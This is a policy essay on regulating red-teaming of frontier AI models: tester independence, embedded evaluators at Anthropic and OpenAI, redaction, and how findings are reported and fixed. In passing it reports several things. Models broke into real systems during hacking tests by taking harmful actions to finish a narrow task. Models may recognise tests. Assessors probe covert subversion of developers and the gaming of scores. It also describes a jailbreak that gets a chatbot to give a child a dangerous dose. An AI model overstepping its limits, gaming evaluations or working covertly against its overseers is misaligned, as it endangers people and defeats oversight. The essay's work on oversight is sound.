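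They recommend that legislation, regulation and even technical standards stay fairly abstract about red-teaming for now. They think testing a frontier model still relies more on judgment than on established science. The results depend heavily on drawing out abilities that a model doesn't readily show, and the best way to do this varies from model to model. The developer's staff know most about how to do it, so a government that prescribed a method would probably prescribe a poor one. Article 55 of the EU AI Act takes roughly this approach.

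Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest. They want regulators and third parties to closely monitor how companies interpret broad principles, governments to urgently build up their own expertise, and the rules to become more specific over time. The monitoring is the weak point, because the EU's AI Office has few people to do it, and an abstract duty with little oversight lets each company decide what the duty means.

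Their treatment of reporting suggests a way around this. They think rules about what companies disclose should already be quite specific, because regulators know roughly what to ask for and companies have reasons to withhold it. Much of the dosage specification consists of such rules. A regulator can require the developer to fix the model version, threat model, number of attempts, success criterion and stopping rule in advance, and to report all of them, without knowing the best way to attack the model. Those requirements should go out of date slowly, and would let an outsider compare two exercises. Attack techniques change every few months, so the standard should leave them to the testers.

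Prescribed numbers and test questions fall somewhere in between. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for consistent checks against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Taylor, who set up CAISI and now runs an AI company, worries that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to verify them. Public tests would let outsiders repeat a company's results, but a developer could also train its model on the published questions. A chatbot trained on all 840 dosage scenarios might pass them and still fail a new one.

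The regulator could publish the method and a few sample scenarios, keep the rest secret and replace them after each use. But secret scenarios are harder for outsiders to criticise, and they stay secret only if someone other than the developer writes and keeps them. The regulator would also need to set a date for reviewing the numbers, since 4,200 conversations may look like very few once a program can run a million overnight.

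## Who should do the testing, and how independent must they be?

A developer's own staff know its model best, but they work for the company that wants to release it. Outsiders are freer to criticise, but they usually see less and can't stop a release. No current arrangement avoids both problems, so a regulator will probably need more than one kind of tester, and will have to check what "independent" means for each.

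### What makes a tester independent?

Suppose the company behind the medical chatbot announces that an independent team has red-teamed it. A regulator could ask:

1. Who chose the team? A company that can pick from several may pick the gentlest.
2. Who paid, and would a harsh report cost the team its next contract?
3. Who set the scope? The company could have limited the team to questions in English about headaches.
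4. What access did the team have, and for how long?
5. Who could block or edit the report?
6. Does the team's employer also sell the company advice? A firm that helped design the chatbot's dose filter would be testing its own work.

A tester can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. The four main arrangements usually compare like this:

| | Internal team | Contracted outsiders | Government institute | Unsolicited researchers |
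|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by | The developer | Usually the developer | The government | Themselves |
| Paid by | The developer | The developer or donors | Taxpayers | Employers, grants or nobody |
| Scope set by | The developer | Negotiation | Negotiation, or the law | Themselves |
| Access | The deepest | Whatever the contract allows | Whatever the agreement or law allows | Usually the public product |
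| Who can block or edit the findings | The developer | Often the developer, in part | The government, sometimes the developer | Nobody directly |
| Other business with the developer | They are its employees | Possible | The government may be a customer | Possible, for instance if they work for a rival |

Contracted outsiders can have considerable freedom over method. OpenAI says some of its external testing is open-ended, with outside teams applying their own methods to early versions of a model. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, hacking and laboratory planning. But OpenAI coordinated the exercise, and a company that chooses a tester who specialises in one risk has largely decided which risk gets tested.

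Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but they can face political pressure from their own governments. Such pressure reportedly kept the results of the 2024 exercise in Arlington from being published. In the US and the UK, the institutes also test mostly by agreement, so a developer can decline. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can legally demand access to a model.

Researchers who test models uninvited pick their own targets and are not bound by a contract, but their access is limited. They could not have found the problem that SecureBio identified in GPT-6.2 Astra before release, because the problem appeared only when the filters were off.

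### Knowledge and power

Insiders know which safeguards their colleagues added in a hurry, and they can test a model while it is still in training. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need the same knowledge and access. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when it may already have caused problems inside the company. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which testing the model alone can't show, and a model may detect that it is being tested.

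Apollo's main example is the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026, which happened well before the model involved was finished. Apollo has an interest in the argument, since it has been working to become an embedded evaluator, one whose staff work inside the developer. But the example is hard to rebut, because testing just before release could not have prevented a breach that had already happened.

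Feffer and colleagues warned that insiders may never recommend blocking a release. This can happen without dishonesty if a team comes to expect that managers will delay a launch only for a very serious finding. OpenAI's decision to slow development after testing GPT-6 Astra shows that managers do sometimes listen, but they were free to ignore the results.

Outside testers can recommend a delay without risking their jobs, but someone else has to impose it. Amazon's report of a jailbreak in June 2026 apparently led the Commerce Department to act against Anthropic's models, but few outside testers have Amazon's influence in Washington.

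Outsiders can also come under pressure, even when they take no money from developers. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents, spent early 2026 assessing agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR was unusually frank about the terms in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. No company could veto the report, but each could withdraw before approving any disclosures, without the public finding out. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

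METR says its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and it acknowledges that these relationships influenced its judgement calls, including which redactions it contested. It stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim you can't solidly defend is often good practice. But a tester that needs a developer's permission to do its work has a reason to avoid offending that developer, regardless of who funds the tester.

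### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices, and can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessors.

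Anthropic chose METR but doesn't fund it. METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses any from employees of frontier AI companies. It accepts a significant amount of free model use from those companies, which it needs for its research and evaluations. This makes METR less dependent on them than being paid by them would, but the free use would be expensive to replace.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's findings. It can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in each category. Anthropic's other evaluators, which include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish, according to Anthropic. A regulator would also want to know what else a consulting firm sells to Anthropic or to Anthropic's customers.

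Two METR reviews from that autumn show why the absence of a veto matters less than it seems to. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto their review because they had started it before the new arrangement. Anthropic didn't use the veto and redacted nothing. For the second review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw far more private information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

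The reviews covered different subjects, so the comparison is imperfect. But the first relied only on Anthropic's internal report, which left little for the company to remove. A tester with deeper access can find more, including more information that the developer may want to redact. In the second review, Anthropic also had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than a short list of sensitive categories.

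METR was still willing to criticize its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR probably would not have published that if it were there merely for show.

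Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay came out a month before the details of the arrangement did. As evidence that METR lacks independence, Gyges quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

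METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that these ties haven't silenced it. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, but those examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Nobody knows how METR or Anthropic would behave if a finding threatened an important release.

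### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Apollo set out its terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce did so in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collects the terms of all four. They compare with METR's position at Anthropic as follows:

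| | Access | Scope | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff on site, with tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic's models and safety practices | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with possible redactions |
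| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Independent publication, with possible redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and gaming of the scoring | Editorial control, with possible redactions and no results on internal-only models |
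| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models | Monitoring and debugging of training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some lessons made public |

METR therefore has broad access at one company and a much narrower assignment at the other. It sets its own priorities within that assignment, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to let it test the monitoring systems as well. Apollo's work is the closest to ordinary red-teaming. It will examine the claim, among others, that even strong red-teaming does not get OpenAI's models to subvert their developers' control.

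Transluce describes its conditions in the most detail. OpenAI doesn't pay it, beyond covering computing costs and providing equipment and a workspace. But OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant any further access the team requests. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

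The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and if Apollo is right about the dangers of internal use, Transluce's findings about such models could matter most. The board committee would see those findings, but the public would not.

Apollo has a different problem. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers still won't get the missing facts, but these terms should make it harder to mistake a gap in a report for a clean result.

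Critics told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

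The critics seem right about the promise. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. But OpenAI can fairly say that it has given access to more organisations than it had to. Several narrow investigations by different specialists may also find things that one broad investigation misses.

Goodfire's role is the least like independent testing. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. OpenAI also reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. Its work is no less useful for finding faults, but a regulator shouldn't count it as an outside opinion on whether OpenAI's models are safe.

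### Who qualifies as an auditor?

Under the September 2026 White House accord, signatories are due to hire outside auditors or evaluators by the end of December. In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune commentary, Desai (2026) points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality.

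Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain customers from the stricter standards the article recommends. But the gap is real, because OpenAI says its embedded assessments fulfill its commitments under the accord, and the accord provides no basis for deciding whether an assessment meant mainly for OpenAI's own researchers should count.

Choosing testers is difficult partly because the job needs two kinds of expertise. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. A good red-teamer might get the medical chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose in minutes without noticing that half the patients' complaints were missing from the company's records. An accountant might notice that but not know how to attack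 the chatbot.

### Accreditation and conflict rules

One remedy is to accredit testers, as EU law already allows for testers who simulate attacks on banks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods and independent reviews of the assessors' work. An early commercial model comes from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. They have combined a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its agents. Repeating the tests is sensible because results go out of date quickly.

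The objection is that nobody can yet say what skills an accredited tester should have. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of verifying and auditing puts "the cart before the horse". She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make the kind of standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject. Cotra works at METR but was not writing on its behalf. If she is right, an accreditation body would reward good paperwork and might shut out the researchers who are still developing the methods.

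This objection is strong for loss of control but weak for more familiar risks. Pharmacists already know what a dangerous dose is, and security testers know how to look for leaked patient records. A regulator could accredit testers for those subjects now and wait on the others. It would also have to keep assessments affordable for smaller developers, whose models would otherwise go untested.

Conflict-of-interest rules are easier to write. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, and the Illinois audit law forbids auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other. A rule could also bar testers from selling advice to the developer for a year or two before and after an assessment. OpenAI's terms include cooling-off periods of some kind.

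Social ties are harder to rule out, because the people who understand frontier models best have often worked, studied or lived with people at the companies that build them. If a regulator strictly applied the standard used for accountants, it might be left with testers who have no conflicts but know little about where to look for problems. A more workable rule would forbid testers from holding shares in the developer or giving it paid advice. It would also require the testing organisation to disclose close personal ties and keep the people who have them off the assessment.

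### Paying through a pool

A regulator could also stop developers from paying testers directly. Each developer would pay a fee into a common fund, and the fund's managers or the regulator would choose the tester. The team that red-teamed the medical chatbot would then have no need to please the company to be hired again.

This shifts the problem to whoever runs the fund. A government could give the work to the cheapest bidder, or avoid a tester whose last report had embarrassed it. Testers also depend on developers for more than money. METR takes no money from AI companies but still held back in 2026 to protect its relationships with them. Transluce is unpaid, but OpenAI approves its staff. Pooled payment would need to come with a legal right of access, so that a developer could not punish a tester for criticism by shutting it out next time.

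Anthropic appears to accept that the present arrangement is incomplete. According to EconoTimes, the company aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark proposed a more ambitious scheme in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private companies to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these companies but could choose which. The licensed regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, while the government checked their results and withdrew the licences of those that failed. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be subject to such a scheme.

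Red-teaming is a natural service for such a regulator to provide. Suppose the government decided that medical chatbots must not recommend a dangerous dose more than once in 1,000 conversations. One licensed regulator might send in pharmacists for a month, and another might run automated attackers every night and have doctors check the results. The government could test a sample of the chatbots each regulator oversees and compare the failure rates, without needing to know in advance which approach was better.

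One objection is that developers would choose the most lenient regulator. There are also very few frontier developers. If the accord's six signatories were the whole market and three regulators had two clients each, a regulator that lost one client would lose half its customers. The government can respond to both problems by revoking a regulator's licence, but only if it can tell that the regulator is doing badly. It could count dangerous doses, but for help with biological weapons it would have nothing to count until it was too late, unless it ran a skilled red team of its own. A shortage of that skill in government is a large part of the case for private regulators. The scheme therefore looks better suited to common, measurable harms than to catastrophic ones.

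### Protecting uninvited researchers

Developers' terms of service often forbid what uninvited researchers have to do to red-team a model, such as trying to get past its safeguards. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argue that researchers who test models without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, and that some hold back as a result. Companies run access programmes for researchers, but they choose who gets in.

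Two protections have been proposed for good-faith safety research that follows a developer's rules for disclosing flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would promise not to sue over such research. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for it. The technical safe harbour matters because a developer can suspend accounts quickly and with almost no consequences for itself, whereas lawsuits are slow and make it look bad.

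A developer could object that it can't tell a researcher from an attacker. Either might spend a week trying to extract instructions for making a pathogen, and a regulator would want the developer to close suspicious accounts as a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues suggest letting independent bodies such as universities vouch for researchers, or giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. Vetting would help the developer, but it would favour people with the right affiliations, and this kind of testing is valuable partly because it includes unknown outsiders. Vetting is probably worthwhile despite this drawback for the most dangerous subjects. For a chatbot's advice on painkillers, it makes more sense to protect anyone who reports what they find and doesn't touch other people's data.

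A developer's promise also binds only that developer. A prosecutor, or another company whose systems the research touched, could still take legal action, so full protection would need legislation.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) also proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and a way to pass reports on to other developers whose models may have the same flaw. The objection is the workload. Judging 200 reports at DEF CON in 2024 took a lot of work, and a popular chatbot has far more users than that contest had participants. A standard form would filter out some of the weakest reports, but the developer would still need people to read the rest.

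## What must be reported, and what must follow from a finding?

A red-team report should show a regulator how hard the testers looked, what they found, what they left untested and which flaws remain in the released version. Each serious finding needs a named person to fix it, a deadline, and a retest before release. Developers rarely publish all of this, and current rules mostly let them decide what happens after a bad result.

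### The minimum report

Feffer and colleagues propose that every report cover at least the resources the exercise used, whether it met goals set beforehand, the fixes its findings led to, and any other relevant evaluations of the same system, including later ones.

For the medical chatbot, the first item would show whether "extensive red-teaming" meant that eight pharmacists tested it for a month or that two employees tested it for an afternoon. The second would stop the company from defining success after seeing the results. Other evaluations matter because a later test may overturn an earlier result.

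The section on fixes is likely to be the thinnest. Feffer and colleagues found that developers and researchers typically proposed more training as the remedy. They rarely or never mentioned monitoring the model's inputs and outputs, or refusing to deploy it in some settings. A regulator could ask which of these options a company considered and why it rejected any of them.

A report could cover all four items accurately and still mislead a regulator about the product. Suppose the developer tested the chatbot in March, gave it a search tool in April and released it in May. The March results would describe a version that no patient used, so the developer should identify the released version and list every change since the test.

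The report should also state what nobody tested. Feffer and colleagues want it to name any significant risks the team knowingly left out. A pediatrician, for example, would learn more from a statement that the team did not test advice about babies than from another page of prompts the model correctly refused.

The last addition is a list of unresolved findings. A company that has fixed 18 of 20 flaws can write a truthful and reassuring paragraph about those 18, but the regulator mostly needs to know about the other two and why the company released the product without fixing them.

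Developers can write frankly about the limits of their evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on ways its conclusions about misalignment could be wrong. For example, its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. But a general caution like this doesn't replace a list of known flaws.

### Who should see which details?

Publishing everything would give attackers a collection of working attacks. Tiered disclosure is a way around this. The regulator gets the full report, other developers get findings that may apply to their own models, and the public gets a summary. For the chatbot, it could work like this:

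| | Regulator | Other developers | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Full records and costs | Nothing | Number of testers, days and attempts |
| Results | Every conversation, including failed runs | Nothing | Failures out of attempts, and the pass mark |
| Fixes | Technical details | What worked against a shared flaw | What changed, in plain words |
| Other evaluations | Full results | Nothing | A list with the main results |
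| Not tested | Everything left out, and why | Nothing | The same list, without technical details |
| Unresolved findings | The prompts that still work | The type of flaw and how to test for it | How many, how serious, and what users should avoid |
| Version | Exact version and all later changes | Nothing | Version name, and whether it changed after testing |

The risk of helping attackers is a strong reason to withhold prompts that still work, but a much weaker reason to withhold most other details. For example, knowing that eight pharmacists tested a chatbot for 20 days doesn't help anyone jailbreak it. The list of untested areas is a harder case, because an attacker who reads that nobody tested Vietnamese may well start there. But Vietnamese-speaking patients also need to know this, and the company could solve the problem by testing in Vietnamese before offering the service in that language.

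Tiers also create a risk, because an office that held working attacks on every leading model would be an obvious target for spies and criminals. The regulator could reduce this risk by inspecting the most dangerous material on the developer's premises and keeping no copy.

Other developers need their own tier because their models can have the same flaws. OpenAI patched the flaw that had made ChatGPT reveal its training data, but Google later released models that had it too. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. Sharing findings requires more care when anyone can download the model, because the developer can't repair copies people already have. For flaws without a patch, especially in such models, Sinha and colleagues suggest planning for longer delays before disclosure and for coordination among more parties.

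Feffer and colleagues ask for a justification whenever a report withholds or delays details. A regulator could also make redactions temporary, so that a prompt became public once the fix had passed a retest. California's SB 53 already requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted version for five years. But SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets as well as for security, so a developer can withhold evidence that wouldn't help an attacker.

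### What Anthropic withheld

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August risk report show how this kind of secrecy affects a public document. The report is broader than a red-team report, since Anthropic uses tests, monitoring records and past experience to argue that catastrophic risks are low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives its length as 186 pages and the period it covers as February to July 2026. METR reviewed two sections after reading a fuller version than the public one.

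In the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk from misaligned models was low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

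Anthropic removed nothing from that review, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Public readers could therefore see METR's whole judgement but not the examples behind part of it. Without METR's review, they would probably have had more confidence in the monitoring than the full evidence warranted.

METR had far more evidence for its November assessment of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October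 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

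A careful reader could still tell from the public information that "twice as fast" was a rough figure. METR's main estimate, based on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, was that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

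But readers could not check how METR had weighed the hidden evidence. This is a serious gap because, by METR's own account, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst might have reached a different conclusion.

Anthropic also sounded more certain in the public version of its report than in the private one. It wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

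The need for secrecy does not seem to justify that difference. A rival learns nothing about training a model from Anthropic's doubts about a number, and Anthropic later let METR publish an estimate of 1.9. A regulator could let companies omit evidence from the public version but forbid them to express more certainty there than in the full one. Only someone with both versions could enforce this rule, and METR had both because Anthropic chose to share them.

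On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based this decision on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so METR's influence on the decision is unclear.

A regulator could copy some simple practices from METR's earlier work. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR staff read the unredacted report and described the redactions planned for the public version. For its study of four companies that spring, METR wrote each company a private report and then let it approve which non-public evidence to use, as backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* explains. The published study opens with a statement that, except where noted, METR had left out no redacted information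 important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes almost no effort to write and lets readers know whether the omissions matter.

### One finding, from discovery to closure

Suppose a pharmacist on the chatbot's red team poses as a father who insists that his doctor approved a high dose of paracetamol for his toddler. The chatbot agrees to twice the safe dose. The company could handle the finding in seven steps:

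1. **Record.** The pharmacist saves the conversation and the version number, then repeats the attempt 20 times. The chatbot gives the dangerous answer six times.
2. **Severity.** A doctor who has no part in the launch rates the finding as critical, because it could kill a child and an ordinary parent could trigger it by accident.
3. **Owner.** The company names one manager who is responsible for the repair and has the authority to change the product.
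4. **Deadline.** The manager must fix the flaw before launch. If patients were already using the chatbot, the company would block all advice on children's doses that day and allow perhaps two weeks for a proper repair.
5. **Fix.** Engineers add a separate program that checks every dose against a medical reference.
6. **Retest.** The pharmacist repeats the original attempt and tries new ones, including some in other languages. Someone also checks that the chatbot still answers safe questions.
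7. **Decision.** A named executive closes the finding or accepts the remaining risk in writing, and the regulator receives the reasons.

The retest has to be larger than the test that found the flaw. If the chatbot still failed 30% of the time, it would have less than a 0.1% chance of getting through 20 independent attempts without a failure (0.7^20). Twenty clean attempts would show that the fix had helped, but they would not rule out a failure rate of almost 14%, which is far too high when the failure is a dose that could kill a child. The company would need about 300 clean attempts to rule out a failure rate above 1%.

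OpenAI got through most of this path in 18 days when it repaired the weakness that SecureBio had found in GPT-6.2 Astra.

Closing a finding should also include a search for the same problem elsewhere, and preparing for an outside review can improve that search. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts but left some out. It found them in August while assembling records for METR, the outside reviewer, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

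### Flaws that outlast the report

Reporting a flaw often doesn't get it fixed, as Feffer and colleagues found with published jailbreaks. When OpenAI did respond to the attack on ChatGPT's training data, it also changed its terms of use to forbid such attacks. Such a ban won't stop criminals, but it could discourage honest researchers from checking whether the fix works.

A developer can also disclose a flaw in its model and still be harmed by it later. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames its July incidents partly on poor operational security and partly on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. Nobody has a reliable way to train such tendencies out of a model, but a company that knows about them has good reason to check that its test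 environment is cut off from the internet.

Safeguards can fail unnoticed too. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) had a gap for eleven months. The company then revised its assessment of known chemical and biological threats for the worse. A retest before launch can't catch a gap that opens afterwards, so someone has to repeat the test on the live product.

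Cybersecurity has dealt with similar problems by giving the tester and the host (the organisation that owns the system) matching duties. Sinha and colleagues set them out roughly as follows:

| | Host | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | Defines the scope and the evidence it will need for repairs | Advises from experience, then keeps to the agreed scope |
| After a finding | Works with the tester on a fix | Demonstrates the flaw and argues fairly for how serious it is |
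| Warning others | Agrees who will do it, and keeps the tester informed | Does it if responsible, and otherwise may check on progress |
| Publication | Permits it after a grace period | Follows the agreed disclosure policy |

In AI, developers' terms often leave good-faith testers unprotected, and researchers often skip standard disclosure procedures. The duty to argue fairly is worth writing into a contract, because people will soon stop reading reports from a tester who calls every rude answer critical.

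In cybersecurity, the possibility that a tester will publish a flaw pressures the host to act. This works less well when the flaw has no known fix, because publishing it exposes users without giving the developer a way to protect them. The tester then needs somewhere else to take the finding, such as a regulator that can order the developer to restrict the product.

METR (2026) shows how to leave a public record of a disagreement. In a review published in May, it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic planned changes, and METR published both its original review and an updated one that took them into account. Publishing both reviews let readers see the criticism as well as the response.

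### What the law could require

Disclosure is the mildest legal consequence of a finding, and SB 53 requires little more. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this approach on the grounds that legislators may lock in ineffective policies if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence they lack. It leaves companies to design their own risk management and publish the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims.

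This is a reasonable way to begin, but the checking is the less developed half, since SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to repeat a test or read the unredacted results. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. They also treat the triage of incident reports as one of the state's important early choices. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.)

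Officials could check a red-teaming claim from a company's published summary by asking for the records behind it and having their own testers repeat a sample of the attacks. METR's October review suggests this would be worthwhile, since seeing the withheld examples changed METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

A stronger law could require developers to repair the flaws they find. The dangerous dose is simple enough to fix, because a program can check doses. For a flaw with no complete fix, the law could only require measures that reduce the harm. It would also have to require that repairs pass a retest, or a developer could block the pharmacist's exact wording and call the flaw fixed.

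Delaying a release protects people before anyone gets hurt, but it hurts the developer most when rivals are about to launch, so the developer has a strong reason to rate a critical finding as only serious. If severity ratings can delay a launch, someone other than the developer should be able to review them.

Liability makes the developer pay after harm occurs. It can compensate a poisoned child's family even if no official foresaw the accident. It is much less useful for a catastrophe, because the damage could exceed what the company could pay. Liability also turns a red-team report into evidence, since a parent's lawyer could use the pharmacist's finding to show that the company knew of the danger.

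The consequences can be combined. For the chatbot, a regulator could require the company to disclose every finding, fix the serious ones and delay release if any could lead to a death. Courts could then deal with harm from flaws that the company knew about and did not fix.

### Will companies stop looking?

A company that is penalized for every flaw it finds has a reason to find fewer. It could hire less rigorous testers, shorten the exercise or ask testers to report by phone to avoid a written record. Penalties for findings could therefore make products less safe, even if each penalty seemed fair.

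One option is to protect those who report. American aviation has done this since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. An AI regulator could similarly promise not to fine developers for flaws they report promptly and repair on time.

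Individuals need protection as well, because the person who finds a flaw may not be the one who decides whether to report it. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks when they disclose serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. Contractors and outside testers would need similar protection from their contracts or another law.

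A second answer is to punish concealment much more heavily than the flaw. Suppose reporting the dose problem would delay the launch and cost the company $10 million, and the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering a hidden report. A company that cared only about money would hide the report unless the penalty exceeded $200 million ($10 million ÷ 0.05). SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation would not deter it even if discovery were certain. If inspections raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough. Reputation and conscience also matter, but the calculation shows why a regulator with few inspectors can't rely on fines.

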